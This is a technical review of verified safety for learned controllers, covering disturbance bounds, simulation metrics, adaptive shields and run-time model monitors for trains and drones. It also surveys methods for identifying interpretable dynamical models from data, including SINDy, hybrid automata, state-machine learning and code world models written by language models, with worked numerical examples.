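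Suppose a quadrotor is 1.5 metres up and falling at 3 m/s, and that full thrust slows its fall by 4 m/s². With no disturbance, it needs 1.125 metres to stop, so $V$ is 0.375. If a disturbance can accelerate it downward at up to 1 m/s², it may need the full 1.5 metres, and $V$ is zero. With a bound of 2 m/s², it may need 2.25 metres, so the state is unsafe. If the bound exceeds 4 m/s², no state is safe, because the disturbance can force the vehicle down even at full thrust.

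The learned controller may do anything while $V$ is positive. When $V$ reaches zero, a supervising program imposes the action that is best against the worst disturbance:

$$\kappa^*(x) = \arg\max_{u}\ \min_{d \in \hat{D}(x)} \nabla V(x) \cdot f(x, u, d)$$

A wider bound lowers $V$ and leaves the learner a smaller region to explore, but if the bound is too narrow, the proof may not apply to the real vehicle. Fisac and colleagues set the bound from flight data with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that estimates an unknown function and the uncertainty of that estimate at each point. Raising the required confidence from 95 to 99.9 percent widens such a bound by about two thirds. At either level, the confidence applies to each state separately, not to all states at once. The calculations also require a lot of computation when there are many state variables, and this model has only two.

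### Measuring the distance between model and plant

A disturbance bound limits the error in the model's equations at each instant. Engineers can instead bound how far the plant's whole trajectory strays from the model's. If a real train is never more than 20 metres from its predicted position, a controller that stops the modelled train more than 20 metres short of the end point will also keep the real train from passing that point.

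Ghosh, Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *A New Simulation Metric to Determine Safe Environments and Controllers*, write this distance, the standard simulation metric, as

$$d^a = \max_{e}\ \max_{u}\ \|\xi_S(\cdot\,; u) - \xi_M(\cdot\,; u)\|_\infty$$

Here $e$ is a scenario, consisting of a starting state, the obstacles and the goal, and $u$ is now a whole controller. $\xi_S$ and $\xi_M$ are the trajectories of the plant and the model, and the norm is the largest gap between them at any time step. The designer then enlarges every obstacle by $d^a$, shrinks the goal region by the same amount, and looks for a controller that succeeds in the model.

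This margin can be much larger than necessary. Suppose the 20-metre gap comes from a run in which the modelled train stops 30 metres short of the end point and the real train stops 10 metres short. That gap is harmless because both stop before the end point. In another run, the modelled train stops 8 metres short and the real train overshoots by 4 metres. The gap is only 12 metres, but the controller is safe in the model and unsafe on the real train.

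Ghosh and colleagues' metric, SPEC, counts only runs in which the model stays safe but the real system does not, and measures how close the model comes to danger in them. If the earlier train run is the worst of these, stopping the modelled train more than 8 metres short is enough. Ghosh and colleagues prove that, under a condition on the available controllers, no smaller uniform margin would guarantee safety. In a simulated quadrotor test with a model that overestimated the thrust, SPEC was 0.1, while the standard metric, restricted to controllers that were safe in the model, was 0.49. When the model underestimated the thrust, SPEC was correctly zero, since any controller that copes with weak motors also copes with stronger ones.

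In their other test, a car had to stay within half a metre of the lane centre for about six seconds. A driving simulator served as the plant, and the model was a simple set of four equations. In 445 of 2,964 random scenarios, a controller that was safe in the model failed in the simulator. SPEC came to 0.34 metres, so the modelled car had to stay within 0.16 metres of the centre. The failures occurred because the camera software could mistake one lane marking for another when a second car blocked the view. The margin therefore allowed for perception errors, although the model contains only equations of motion.

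No one can run infinitely many scenarios on an unknown plant, so Ghosh and colleagues estimate SPEC from random ones. From 2,964 samples they conclude, with a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong, that in at most 1 percent of scenarios the modelled car meets the tighter requirement and the plant still fails. That 1 percent is a share of all scenarios, so if the modelled car meets the tighter requirement in only a tenth of them, up to a tenth of the controllers that engineers accept could be unsafe. The estimate also rises only on runs in which the plant fails, and on a real road some of those failures would be accidents.

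### Discarding candidate models

Some uncertainty is between a few distinct possibilities, such as whether a pedestrian will keep to the pavement or step into the crossing. Fulton and Platzer (2019), in *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, handle such cases with model update learning. Before deployment, engineers prepare a list of candidate models, each with its own proved control envelope. While the system runs, a program permits only actions that lie in every candidate's envelope. After each action, it compares the observed motion with each candidate's equations and deletes the candidates that don't fit.

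Suppose a train's brakes may slow it at 1, 1.5 or 2 m/s², and the program doesn't know which. At 20 m/s, with a one-second control cycle and an acceleration of 1 m/s², the train would need 241, 167.5 or 130.75 metres of track, respectively, before it may accelerate. The program must require 241 metres, which is enough in all three cases. If the train then brakes for one second and slows from 20 to 18.5 m/s, only the 1.5 m/s² model fits, so the requirement at 20 m/s falls to 167.5 metres.

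These candidate models differ only in how the brakes behave, so accelerating would not have told them apart. Fulton and Platzer therefore add an active version of the method, which sometimes requires a safe action that will rule out a candidate. The train, for example, would test its brakes long before it needs them.

The safety proof is a short induction that assumes one candidate is accurate. That candidate starts on the list, and the program never deletes it because no observation contradicts it. Every permitted action therefore lies in that candidate's envelope, so the candidate's own safety proof applies even though nobody knows which candidate is accurate.

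Active testing eventually rules out a wrong candidate if, in every state, the controller can take an action that is safe under all the candidates and reveals the wrong one. Without this condition, a poorly chosen test can use up the only chance to tell the candidates apart. In Fulton and Platzer's example, the controller may set a number $x$ to 0 or 1 once, at the start. After that, $x$ changes at a rate $F$, and the candidates are $F = 0$, $F = 5$ and $F = x$. Setting $x$ to 0 can rule out $F = 5$, but the other two candidates then both predict that $x$ stays at 0 forever. Setting $x$ to 1 would distinguish all three.

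They tested the method on a simulated cruise control in which an unknown factor multiplied the commanded acceleration. They compared it with their earlier shield, which relies on one model and lifts its restrictions when observations contradict that model. Over 1,000 training episodes, model update learning earned more reward and had no crashes, while the earlier shield had 204. In a second test, a car had to cross an intersection with another car in it and then avoid a pedestrian. The program restored the full list of candidate models between the two tasks, which is safe only if the car leaves the intersection in a state that suits every candidate for the next task.

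Engineers can produce the list of possible models by modifying one model already proved safe. Fulton and Platzer provide a library of modifications that change the equations, the control rule and the proof together. One adds a disturbance, and another makes a stationary obstacle move in a circle and requires the vehicle to keep clear of the whole circle. A third builds linear equations from recorded data.

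The main weakness is the assumption that the list includes an accurate model. If it doesn't, observations may eliminate every candidate. The algorithm as published would then permit every action, because it only rules out actions that are unsafe under some model on the list. The theorem's assumption excludes this case, but a deployed system would need a way to handle an empty list. The candidates may also differ so much that no action is safe under all of them.

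Deletion also relies on exact measurements and a plant that doesn't change during the task. A speed reading that is wrong by 0.1 metres per second could lead to the accurate model being deleted. Good braking on dry rails would rule out a "slippery rails" candidate, which would then be missing when the train reached wet leaves. A candidate that allowed grip to drop at any moment would remain after the dry section, but guarding against that drop would keep the train slow.

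### Narrowing a range by measurement

A list of candidates is awkward for a quantity like brake strength, which can take any value in a range. Feng and colleagues leave such quantities as symbols in the proof and use statistics to narrow their ranges at run time. In one of their train examples, the controller commands an acceleration $u$ of at least $-B$, and the train's actual acceleration is

$$a = \theta u + \varphi$$

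where $\theta$ is the strength of the response and $\varphi$ is a constant offset. Both are unknown. The shield keeps a lower bound $\underline{\theta}$ and an upper bound $\bar{\theta}$ on the first, and an upper bound $\bar{\varphi}$ on the second. Full braking then slows the train by at least $\underline{\theta}B - \bar{\varphi}$, the guaranteed braking rate, which must be positive. The invariant is the same as for the simple train, with this rate in place of $B$:

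$$x + \frac{v^2}{2(\underline{\theta}B - \bar{\varphi})} \le e$$

Suppose $B$ is 2 m/s² and the first bounds are $\underline{\theta} = 0.7$ and $\bar{\varphi} = 0.2$. The guaranteed braking rate is 1.2 m/s², and the worst-case stopping distance from 20 m/s is about 167 metres. Measurements then tighten the bounds to 0.95 and 0.1. The guaranteed rate rises to 1.8 m/s² and the worst-case stopping distance falls to about 111 metres, although the brakes haven't changed.

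The train may also accelerate harder than commanded, which is why the shield needs $\bar{\theta}$. If that bound falls from 1.2 to 1.05 over the same period, the track the shield requires before permitting a one-second command of 1 m/s² drops from about 212 to 145 metres. The proof still holds, because it covers all bounds that contain the true values and give a positive braking rate. The proof also requires that tighter bounds never make a safe state count as unsafe.

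The bounds come from noisy measurements of the acceleration, $\omega = \theta u + \varphi - \eta$, where $\eta$ is random noise with a known distribution. Two measurements under different commands give

$$\theta = \frac{\omega_j - \omega_i}{u_j - u_i} + \frac{\eta_j - \eta_i}{u_j - u_i}$$

The shield can compute the first fraction but can't observe the second. It can, however, calculate an allowance that the noise exceeds only with some small probability $\varepsilon$. For a single direct reading of acceleration, with normally distributed noise of standard deviation 0.2 m/s² and $\varepsilon$ set to one in a million, the allowance is 0.95 m/s². That is too large to be useful when the brakes provide a deceleration of only about 2 m/s². Averaging 100 independent readings reduces the allowance to 0.095 m/s².

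Each update draws its $\varepsilon$ from a safety budget, the total probability of failure the engineers will tolerate. A budget of one in a million allows ten updates at one in ten million each. Once the budget is used up, the bounds stop improving but the shield keeps working. Feng and colleagues prove that the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most the initial budget, however long the system runs, provided the plant fits the model for some values of the unknowns.

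A second learned component, the inference policy, chooses when to use the budget and which readings to combine. It must choose without access to the measured values, or it could keep the readings that noise made favourable and ignore the others. If a train really brakes at 1.5 m/s², the most favourable of 100 readings with the noise above would typically suggest about 2 m/s². The shield also never reuses a reading in a later control cycle, because the state in that cycle may depend on the reading. A choice based on the state could then still favour readings that noise made favourable.

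Another version of the shield handles track whose slope varies. If $f(x)$ is the acceleration due to the slope at position $x$, and it changes by at most $k$ per metre, a reading at $x_i$ gives a bound elsewhere:

$$f(x) \le \omega_i + k|x - x_i| + \eta_i$$

Averaging many readings reduces noise, but some come from far away and give weaker bounds. In Feng and colleagues' tests, small batches worked better on irregular track with precise sensors, and large batches worked better on regular track with noisy sensors. The learned inference policy performed at least roughly as well as the better batch size in both settings.

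The table gives the average reward after training in their simulated case studies. For a fair comparison, all the controllers received estimates of the unknowns, but only the adaptive shield used them to permit more actions.

| Task | No shield | Fixed shield | Adaptive shield | Training crashes without a shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train going up and down one hill | 8.3 | 5.5 | 7.0 | 111 |
| Train on irregular tracks, precise sensor | 10.0 | 5.8 | 9.1 | 103 |
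| Train on regular tracks, noisy sensor | 9.5 | 5.8 | 9.1 | 94 |
| Robot crossing a river at night | 3.9 | −5.0 | 4.2 | 326 |
| Aircraft avoiding an intruder | 6.7 | 4.5 | 6.6 | 987 |

Neither shield allowed a crash, in training or afterwards, and the adaptive shield recovered most of the reward lost with the fixed one. In the river task, the robot doesn't know where the bridge is and can see it only from nearby with its lamp on. It never learned to cross with the fixed shield, but with the adaptive one it learned to approach the water, switch on the lamp and follow the bank until it found the bridge. In the aircraft task, the intruder may or may not be following the same collision-avoidance rules. Once the shield has established that the intruder is, the aircraft can manoeuvre more gently.

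The method is also fairly practical. It added less than 15 percent to training time, and 27 of the 32 statements that needed proof required little or no human help. Feng and colleagues report that an experienced user could prove each of the other five in under an hour.

The simulators were designed to satisfy the assumptions, so the theorem already predicted that there would be no crashes. Real brakes may not have a constant response. Suppose the guaranteed rate has risen from 1.2 to 1.8 m/s² on dry rails, and the train then reaches a stretch where it can manage only 1.3. The original shield's assumption of 1.2 would still hold, but the adapted shield would overestimate the train's braking. This version doesn't allow for a change like the one at Talerddig.

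The slope version does allow change, but no faster than $k$. Feng and colleagues prefer such explicit limits to Gaussian processes, whose assumptions they consider nearly impossible to validate by experiment. This preference seems reasonable for slopes, which surveyors can measure before any train runs, but is much less convincing for grip, which depends on the weather.

### Checking the model at run time

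All of these guarantees depend on the plant belonging to a family of models, and a model monitor can check this as the plant runs. Suppose a train starts braking at 20 m/s and, in the model, decelerates at exactly 2 m/s². After one second, it should have covered 19 metres and slowed to 18 m/s. If it actually decelerates at 1.5 m/s², it covers 19.25 metres and slows only to 18.5 m/s, so the monitor raises an alarm. If the model instead allows any deceleration of at least 2 m/s², the monitor also accepts the lower speeds that harder braking would produce. A wider family therefore leads to fewer false alarms as well as larger margins.

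A monitor can only check motion that has already happened. Fisac and colleagues gave an early account of how to act on such evidence before the system reaches a dangerous state. Their supervising program continually recalculates the probability that the disturbance at the current state lies within the bound used in the proof:

$$\lambda(x) = P\big(d(x) \in \hat{D}(x)\ \big|\ \text{all measurements so far}\big)$$

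When $\lambda$ falls below a chosen threshold, the program imposes the safe action even if $V$ is still positive. The Gaussian process treats nearby states as similar, so a surprising measurement also reduces confidence in places the vehicle hasn't reached yet.

An experiment tested the check by turning on a fan near a quadrotor that had never encountered one. The quadrotor backed away from the disturbed region and stayed safe. Without the check, the disturbance could drive it into the ground, even under a robust safety controller.

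The formal guarantee is weaker than this result might suggest. With probability at least $\lambda$, the safe action keeps $V$ from falling at that moment, but this does not guarantee anything about the rest of the flight. A lasting guarantee requires computing the probability that the bound holds at every point on a surface in the state space. Fisac and colleagues could only approximate this probability from samples, and the numerical methods available to them could efficiently handle about 25 points at a time.

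### What a fallback can still do

When the alarm goes off, the supervising program chooses the safe action using $V$, which comes from the model now in doubt. Fisac and colleagues prove that this action can still keep the vehicle safe if the model is wrong only in some places. The states where $V$ equals some number $\alpha \ge 0$ form a shell around the states with higher values. If the disturbance bound holds everywhere on that shell, a vehicle that starts inside it and takes the safe action can't get out, whatever errors the model contains elsewhere.

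This is why it helps to retreat early. A quadrotor with a high $V$ has many shells between it and the ground, and only one of them has to be sound. If it waits until $V$ is zero to retreat, only the last shell remains. However, the theorem doesn't identify a sound shell, and there may not be one.

There is none for a train with weak brakes, because the same error is present at every speed and position where the train has to brake. The fallback is full braking, which doesn't help if the train is already braking fully when the alarm goes off.

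The fallback is more useful when the error is in a part of the model the fallback doesn't use. Suppose the brakes deliver their full 2 m/s², but the engine accelerates the train at 1.5 m/s² instead of 1. Starting from 20 metres per second, one second of acceleration followed by full braking takes about 136 metres. With 140 metres left, the train stops in time. With 130.75 metres left, the shortest distance at which the original envelope permits acceleration, it overshoots by more than 5 metres.

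Engineers can therefore improve a fallback by triggering it while there is still room for it to work, and by making it depend on fewer assumptions, for example by adding a second brake that doesn't need grip between wheel and rail. They can't remove every assumption. Even an emergency stop on a motorway is safe only if the driver behind has enough distance to stop.

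## How are interpretable models of a system built from data?

A list of candidate models, or a proof with unknown constants, starts from existing equations. Engineers can take a train's equations from textbook mechanics. For a drone whose propellers disturb the air around its own wings, the textbook may not be enough, and they have to build at least part of the model from recorded flight data. They could train a neural network to predict the next state, but they usually couldn't read what it had learned. Other methods produce equations, automata or short programs.

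### Sparse regression

The best known method is SINDy, short for sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics, from *Discovering governing equations from data* (Brunton, Proctor and Kutz, 2015). It assumes that the equations governing the system have only a few terms. The engineer lists many candidate terms, and the program finds the combination that best fits the measured rates of change. It then deletes every term whose coefficient is smaller in magnitude than a threshold $\lambda$, fits the remaining terms again, and repeats until there are no more terms to delete.

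A simulated cart used by Aguilar Martín (2026), in *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule*, makes a good small example. Its speed $v$ changes at the rate

$$v' = 3a - 0.3v$$

where $a$ is a motor command between −1 and 1, and the second term is drag. Suppose engineers don't know this law. They choose $v$, $a$ and $v^2$ as candidate terms, so the model is $v' = c_1 v + c_2 a + c_3 v^2$. They then take four readings of $(v, a, v')$, which are (0, 1, 3), (1, 0, −0.3), (2, 1, 2.4) and (1, 1, 2.7). Each reading gives one equation:

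$$c_2 = 3, \quad c_1 + c_3 = -0.3, \quad 2c_1 + c_2 + 4c_3 = 2.4, \quad c_1 + c_2 + c_3 = 2.7$$

Substituting $c_2 = 3$ into the third equation gives $c_1 + 2c_3 = -0.3$. Combining this with the second equation gives $c_3 = 0$ and $c_1 = -0.3$, which also satisfy the fourth. The regression has recovered the law exactly. The reading at speed 2 was necessary because $v$ and $v^2$ are equal at speeds 0 and 1, so readings at those speeds alone cannot distinguish the two terms.

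Now suppose the third rate comes out as 2.5 instead of 2.4. The best fit becomes

$$v' = 3a - 0.35v + 0.05v^2$$

This model matches all four readings exactly, including the wrong one, but is very inaccurate at higher speeds. The real cart can't exceed 10 metres per second, because at that speed drag cancels the motor's force. In the model, the cart accelerates forever at full power, and above 7 metres per second it speeds up even with the motor off.

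With a threshold of 0.1, SINDy deletes the $v^2$ term and refits the other two, which gives $v' = 3a - 0.267v$. The drag is still slightly wrong, but the modelled cart now has a top speed of 11.25 metres per second and slows down when it coasts.

A threshold of 0.3 would wrongly remove drag from the model. The first pass deletes $v^2$ and keeps the drag term, whose coefficient is −0.35. The second fit changes that coefficient to −0.267, so the next pass deletes the drag term too, leaving $v' = 2.73a$ and a cart that coasts forever. Repetition causes the error here, but it is generally necessary. *On the Convergence of the SINDy Algorithm* (2018) proves that the loop converges quickly and can reach solutions that a single round of deletion can't. It gives no formula relating the threshold and the noise to the expected error. Brunton and colleagues suggest testing several thresholds on data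 held back from the fit and choosing the point beyond which extra terms barely improve accuracy.

The size of a coefficient can also be a poor guide to its importance. An air-drag term of $0.001v^2$ has a small coefficient, but at 30 m/s it decelerates a vehicle at 0.9 m/s². The tutorial *An Introduction to Sparse Identification of Nonlinear Dynamics for Engineering Applications* (Li, Larrañaga and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends rescaling candidate terms that differ greatly in magnitude.

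Errors in the rates of change are hard to avoid because sensors rarely measure these rates directly. If engineers calculate acceleration from speed readings taken a tenth of a second apart, two readings that are each wrong by 0.005 metres per second in opposite directions produce the error of 0.1 in the example. With readings a hundredth of a second apart, the error would be ten times larger. Engineers can smooth the data first, or use a "weak" form of SINDy that avoids calculating rates at single moments by comparing changes accumulated over longer stretches. Another variant, ensemble SINDy, fits many models to random parts of the data to show how consistently each term appears.

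### What the engineer has to know already

SINDy can select only from the terms on its list, and lengthening the list does not fully solve this because the number of possible terms grows quickly with the number of variables. With two state variables there are 10 polynomial terms up to the third power, and with ten variables there are 286. The choice of variables also matters. Li and colleagues give the example of a camera that records a pendulum's horizontal and vertical position. The law is complicated in those coordinates, but it is a single sine term if engineers first convert the positions to an angle $\theta$.

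In *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with SINDy*, Arora, da Silva and Moss (2022) show that a little data is enough when the candidate terms are well chosen. They included the controller's actions among the terms and learned a model of each of four standard simulated control tasks from one short run. For a cart balancing a pole, 30 time steps of data were enough to train a controller that needed only two more episodes of practice on the original simulator. The model had 164 coefficients, compared with 613,036 parameters in a competing neural model, but about 70 of the 164 were non-zero, which is still a lot for anyone to read. For a car climbing out of a valley, the model had seven non-zero coefficients and matched the true equations.

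The pole's true equations contain a fraction whose denominator depends on the angle, and no list of polynomial terms includes that. Arora and colleagues relied on the pole staying nearly upright, where simpler terms are a good approximation. Symbolic regression needs no fixed list of terms. It searches over whole expressions built from pieces such as addition, division and sine, so it could in principle find the fraction. The search usually imitates evolution: a program generates many random formulas, keeps those that fit best, alters and recombines them, and repeats. Brunton and colleagues point out that the search takes a lot of computation and scales poorly to large systems. Without a penalty for complexity, it also tends to produce elaborate formulas that fit the noise. The engineer still has to supply the pieces and decide how much extra accuracy justifies a longer formula.

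### Forcing a known property on the model

Engineers often know something about a system before they collect data, and they can require the fitted model to be consistent with that knowledge. In their quadcopter example, Li and colleagues keep the known equations for a rotating rigid body fixed and use SINDy to find only the forces and turning moments from simulator data. Other versions of SINDy constrain a model of fluid flow to conserve energy, according to *Sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics for model predictive control* (2017).

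Stability is harder to impose, because it concerns the whole motion and not a single coefficient. The usual proof uses a Lyapunov function $V$, which is zero at the resting state, positive everywhere else, and never increases as the system moves. Li and Mitrai (2026), in *Learning interpretable and stable dynamical models via mixed-integer Lyapunov-constrained optimization*, search for the equations and $V$ at the same time, choosing the terms of each from a list. They tested this on a pendulum with friction, where $x_1$ is the angle and $x_2$ the rate of turning:

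$$\dot{x}_1 = x_2, \qquad \dot{x}_2 = -\sin x_1 - x_2$$

Their program took 2.7 seconds to find the correct equations and the pendulum's energy, $V = 1 - \cos x_1 + x_2^2/2$, from 400 noise-free points along one swing. Substituting the equations shows that $V$ changes at the rate $-x_2^2$, so it can't increase. When they allowed $V$ only two terms, the program returned the wrong equations, because it had to choose a model whose stability could be proved with such a simple $V$. On a second system with noisy data, the stability constraint made the models more accurate than those of two other sparse-regression methods.

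The program enforces these conditions only at the recorded points, and Li and Mitrai acknowledge that the model may be unstable elsewhere. Suppose engineers require that the cart always loses speed with its motor off, but check this only at the recorded speeds of 1 and 2. The bad model with the $0.05v^2$ term passes, because it predicts that the cart speeds up only above 7. Because the equations and $V$ are ordinary formulas, a separate optimisation program can check the whole range afterwards and would find this error. But if the real plant is unstable, requiring a stable model produces a wrong model.

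### Systems that switch between modes

A hybrid automaton can describe the bouncing ball well, which a single set of equations can't. It lists the modes, the equations of motion in each, the condition for switching from one to another (the guard), and any sudden change in the state at the switch (the reset). Gurung, Waga and Suenaga (2023) build such an automaton in four steps in *Learning nonlinear hybrid automata from input–output time-series data*.

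Their program first cuts each recording where the motion changes abruptly. At every point it estimates the rate of change twice, once from the preceding points and once from the following ones, and compares the two estimates $u$ and $w$ using

$$\frac{\|u - w\|}{\|u\| + \|w\|}$$

After one second, the ball dropped from 20 metres in the earlier example is falling at 10 metres per second, so both estimates are −10 and the formula gives 0. The ball hits the ground after two seconds. If the bounce loses no speed, the estimates there are −20 and +20, and the formula gives 1, the largest possible value. The program cuts the recording at that point.

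Next, it groups segments with similar shapes using dynamic time warping, a measure that can match two curves even if one is stretched in time. Each group becomes a mode. For each mode, the program fits a polynomial differential equation by regression, much as SINDy does before deleting terms. Finally, it infers a guard and a reset for each switch from which groups follow one another in the recordings. For the ball, the guard should be roughly "height is zero and the ball is falling", and the reset should reverse the velocity.

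Engineers have to choose the thresholds for cutting and grouping and the degree of the polynomials. They can also add what they know about how a switch affects each variable. The method assumes that no two modes share the same equations, that at most one kind of switch leads from any mode to any other, and that enough samples separate one switch from the next.

The resulting automaton needs one correction before a verifier can use it, because Gurung and colleagues' automata place no limit on how long the system may stay in a mode. They use the standard definition, under which a guard permits a switch but doesn't force it. The ball in the learned model may therefore bounce at the ground or keep falling through it, and a reachability tool would have to include both outcomes. An engineer can fix this by adding the condition that the height never drops below zero.

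*Synthesis of Hybrid Automata with Affine Dynamics from Time-Series Data* (García Soto, Henzinger and Schilling, 2021) describes a method that allows only linear equations with a constant term, but gives the engineer more control over the fit. The engineer sets an error tolerance, and the program builds an automaton that can reproduce the recordings within that tolerance. The program checks this with reachability analysis, which verifiers also use on the finished model.

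Methods for hybrid systems differ greatly in how much prior knowledge they require. *Hybrid-time PINNs* (2026) assumes that the modes, the possible switches and the form of the equations are known, and fits only the unknown constants. *CHyLL* (2025) needs only the recordings, but it produces a neural representation that nobody can read as an automaton. Yang, Mo and Xiang (2023), in *A Data-Driven Hybrid Automaton Framework to Modeling Complex Dynamical Systems*, take an intermediate approach, with explicit switching conditions and a small neural network for the motion in each mode. They can still compute the model's reachable sets, so a verifier can analyse it even though a person cannot interpret its equations.

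### State machines

Some questions about a system can be answered without modeling its exact motion, such as whether it always passes through "warning" before "alert". A finite state machine, which has a limited number of states and a rule for moving between them, is enough for this. However, algorithms for learning state machines require inputs from a small set of symbols, whereas sensors produce numbers.

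*Synthesizing Behavioural Models of Cyber-Physical Systems Using Automata Learning* (Ayoughi, Jodat and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a method called MELA, which runs the system under varied inputs and trains a decision tree to predict the system's state from each important input. The points where the tree splits become the boundaries between symbols. For example, in a commercial detector of attacks on computer networks, the tree split the number of traffic flows through the router at 454 and 3,500, giving low, medium and high ranges.

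MELA then arranges the recorded runs in a tree, with each run as one path from the root, and merges states that behave compatibly. If the resulting machine reproduces enough new runs, a program called a model checker examines every possible path through it to test whether it meets the engineers' requirements.

The second system was an aircraft autopilot simulation from Lockheed Martin. Ayoughi and colleagues compared MELA with a version that divided each input into the same number of equal-width ranges. Across 15 pairs of machines, MELA's had on average 49.20 percent fewer states and transitions and were 41.71 percent more accurate. The gain in accuracy was statistically significant in nine pairs. In one pair, MELA's machine had 3 states and the other had 290. Seven of MELA's nine machines for the detector reproduced every test run. Its autopilot machines scored 100 percent for climbs and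 86.96 percent for descents, but on only six test runs each.

These results show that where the boundaries are placed matters a great deal, but they are weaker evidence that MELA beats a human expert. Ayoughi and colleagues call the alternative "expertise-based", but only the choice of inputs came from experts or documentation. Its ranges have equal widths, which an expert would probably not have chosen. Some of MELA's machines are also too large to read comfortably, with up to 133 states.

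Merging in MELA can create paths that no recording contains. If the model checker finds a violation on such a path, and the original tree of recordings has none, MELA attributes the violation to merging and reports the requirement as satisfied. This avoids false alarms, but the real system might be able to follow the unrecorded path. Ayoughi and colleagues therefore guarantee their verdicts only for the recorded runs and rely on the test runs as evidence about other runs.

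The autopilot machine also describes the controller and the aircraft together. Engineers can use it to examine that autopilot, but they need new recordings if they replace the autopilot with a neural network. A control envelope requires a model of the plant alone, which here is the aircraft.

### Programs written by language models

A language model can write a dynamical model as a function in ordinary code that takes the current state and action and returns the next state. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the usual loop for producing these "code world models". The language model drafts a program, the computer tests it on recorded transitions, and the language model uses the failures to improve the program or fix its bugs. *Generating Code World Models with Large Language Models* (2024) organises the drafts as a search tree, so that a bad revision doesn't end the process. A related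 system, WorldCoder, collects new transitions as it goes. According to *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026), the usual condition for accepting a program is that it reproduces every sampled transition.

Aguilar Martín applied this procedure to the cart. The simulator moves in steps of 0.1 seconds:

$$v_{k+1} = v_k + 0.1\,(3a_k - 0.3v_k), \qquad x_{k+1} = x_k + 0.1\,v_{k+1}$$

It also has a wall at $x = 8$, where the cart stops instantly. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 received a written description and 40 recorded runs with random commands, then wrote programs that had to match every transition to within a billionth. When the description included the wall, all 40 attempts met this requirement on the first draft. When the description omitted the wall but the recordings contained a collision, both versions worked out the rule from the transitions their programs had failed to match,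 needing at most five revisions.

This is impressive, but the description had already supplied the equations of motion and their constants, so the language models mostly translated them and discovered only the wall. *VisualPatchWorld* (2026) finds the mechanism and its constants in separate steps. A language model writes a bank of 24 general mechanisms from mechanics and robotics before it has seen the task, and the constants are fitted to the recordings.

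Once written, such a program runs quickly and gives the same answer each time. *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) tested a planner that looked ahead with a synthesised program. The planner scored 7.5 points, the same as with the true environment, and planned a whole episode in 0.03 seconds. When a language model predicted each next state instead, planning took 86 seconds and the planner scored zero, though partly because it couldn't parse some of the model's answers.

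### Giving the model to a proof tool

The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) lists formal verification among the advantages of models written as code. The amount of work verification takes depends on the form of the model.

| Method | What the engineer supplies | What a proof tool can use |
|---|---|---|
| SINDy | State variables, candidate terms, threshold | Differential equations, most easily if they are polynomials |
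| Symbolic regression | Building blocks, penalty for complexity | Differential equations, perhaps with functions the tool doesn't support |
| Stability-constrained fitting | Two lists of terms, the resting state | Equations and a candidate Lyapunov function, both still to be checked |
| Hybrid automata learning | Thresholds, type of equation | Modes, equations, guards and resets |
| MELA | A system to run, requirements, thresholds | A finite state machine, for a model checker |
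| Code written by a language model | Recordings, a description, often the equations | A program that someone must first translate |

The cart's program is easy to translate into a hybrid program because it contains only assignments and one test, which hybrid programs also have. But its time steps introduce the same kind of error as the highway simulator's. From rest at full power, the program moves the cart 3 centimetres in the first step, about twice as far as it would move under the continuous law.

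SINDy's output can go straight into the plant part of a hybrid program, but any error in the fit then carries over to the proof. Suppose the faulty reading for the cart had been 2.3 instead of 2.5. After deleting the $v^2$ term, SINDy would return $v' = 3a - 0.333v$. For this model, KeYmaera X could correctly prove that a cart starting from rest never exceeds 9 metres per second, but the real cart would pass that speed after about 7.7 seconds at full power.

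As with the train's brakes, engineers can leave the uncertain drag coefficient as a symbol, $d$. The top speed is then $3/d$, so if they are confident that $d$ is at least 0.25, the proved limit is 12 metres per second. The spread of values from ensemble SINDy may help them choose a range for $d$, but it can't guarantee that the true value lies in that range, since every model in the ensemble may depend on the same faulty sensor.

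In *Controller Synthesis for Safety of Physically-Viable Data-Driven Models*, Ahmadi, Israel and Topcu (2018) model a system with a range of possible rates of change instead of a single equation. They fit a smooth curve to one recorded trajectory, then use a limit on how sharply the motion can change, such as a maximum acceleration, to calculate upper and lower bounds on the rate of change after the recording ends. A barrier certificate must then work for every rate between those bounds. When all the functions involved are polynomials, a computer can search for a certificate by trying to write certain expressions as sums of squares, which can never be negative. The guarantee covers only a limited time, but for a vehicle, a maximum acceleration can be easier to justify than an exact equation.

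## When does a model built from data miss something dangerous?

A limit on acceleration is easy to justify for a cart on an open track, but a cart that hits a wall exceeds the limit because it loses its speed almost at once. If no recording includes a collision, the data contain no evidence of the wall. A program built from those data can match every recorded step exactly and still predict that the cart will drive through the wall.

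### A wall that no recording contains

Aguilar Martín studied this problem with the simulated cart. It starts near position 0, and a wall stands somewhere between 2 and 10 metres to its right. To collect data, the simulator applies random motor commands for 80 steps, or eight seconds. The commands mostly cancel out, so the cart seldom gets far. If each run touches the wall with probability $r$ and the runs are independent, the probability that all $N$ runs miss it is

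$$(1-r)^N$$

With the wall at 10 metres, the estimate of $r$ from 30,000 random runs is 0.0024. The chance of missing the wall is then about 79 percent after 100 runs and 9 percent after 1,000. The table lists the formula's results for four wall positions.

| Wall position | Chance that one run touches it | Chance that 40 runs all miss it | Runs needed to bring that chance below 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
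| 4 m | 13.5% | 0.3% | 21 |
| 6 m | 4.4% | 17% | 67 |
| 8 m | 1.1% | 63% | 262 |
| 10 m | 0.24% | 91% | 1,247 |

If a fraction $r$ of runs with random commands touch the wall, engineers need roughly $3/r$ runs to have a 95 percent chance of recording a contact. Engineers who have never seen the wall don't know $r$, and after forty runs without a contact they can conclude, at 95 percent confidence, only that $r$ is below about 7 percent. A controller that heads for the wall will touch it every time, however small $r$ is.

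### The planner heads for the gap

In the study, a planner steers the cart. At each step it tries out about 200 command sequences in the model and carries out the first command of the best one. It earns a small reward for being more than 6 metres to the left and a larger one for being more than 12 metres to the right. The wall blocks the cart from reaching the larger reward, so a planner with the correct model goes left. With a model that lacks the wall, the planner drives right, hits the wall and keeps pushing, because at every step the model predicts that the cart will pass through.

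This happened in all 20 test episodes at every wall position. With the wall at 8 metres, the average total reward was 0.02, compared with 17.77 for the correct model. Random commands averaged 0.53 because of a few lucky runs, but the stuck planner scored higher than random commands in 86 of 100 paired runs. But a wrong model can be worse than none. In *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models*, planning with a language model's predicted states scored zero, while a simple rule that used no model scored 5.0.

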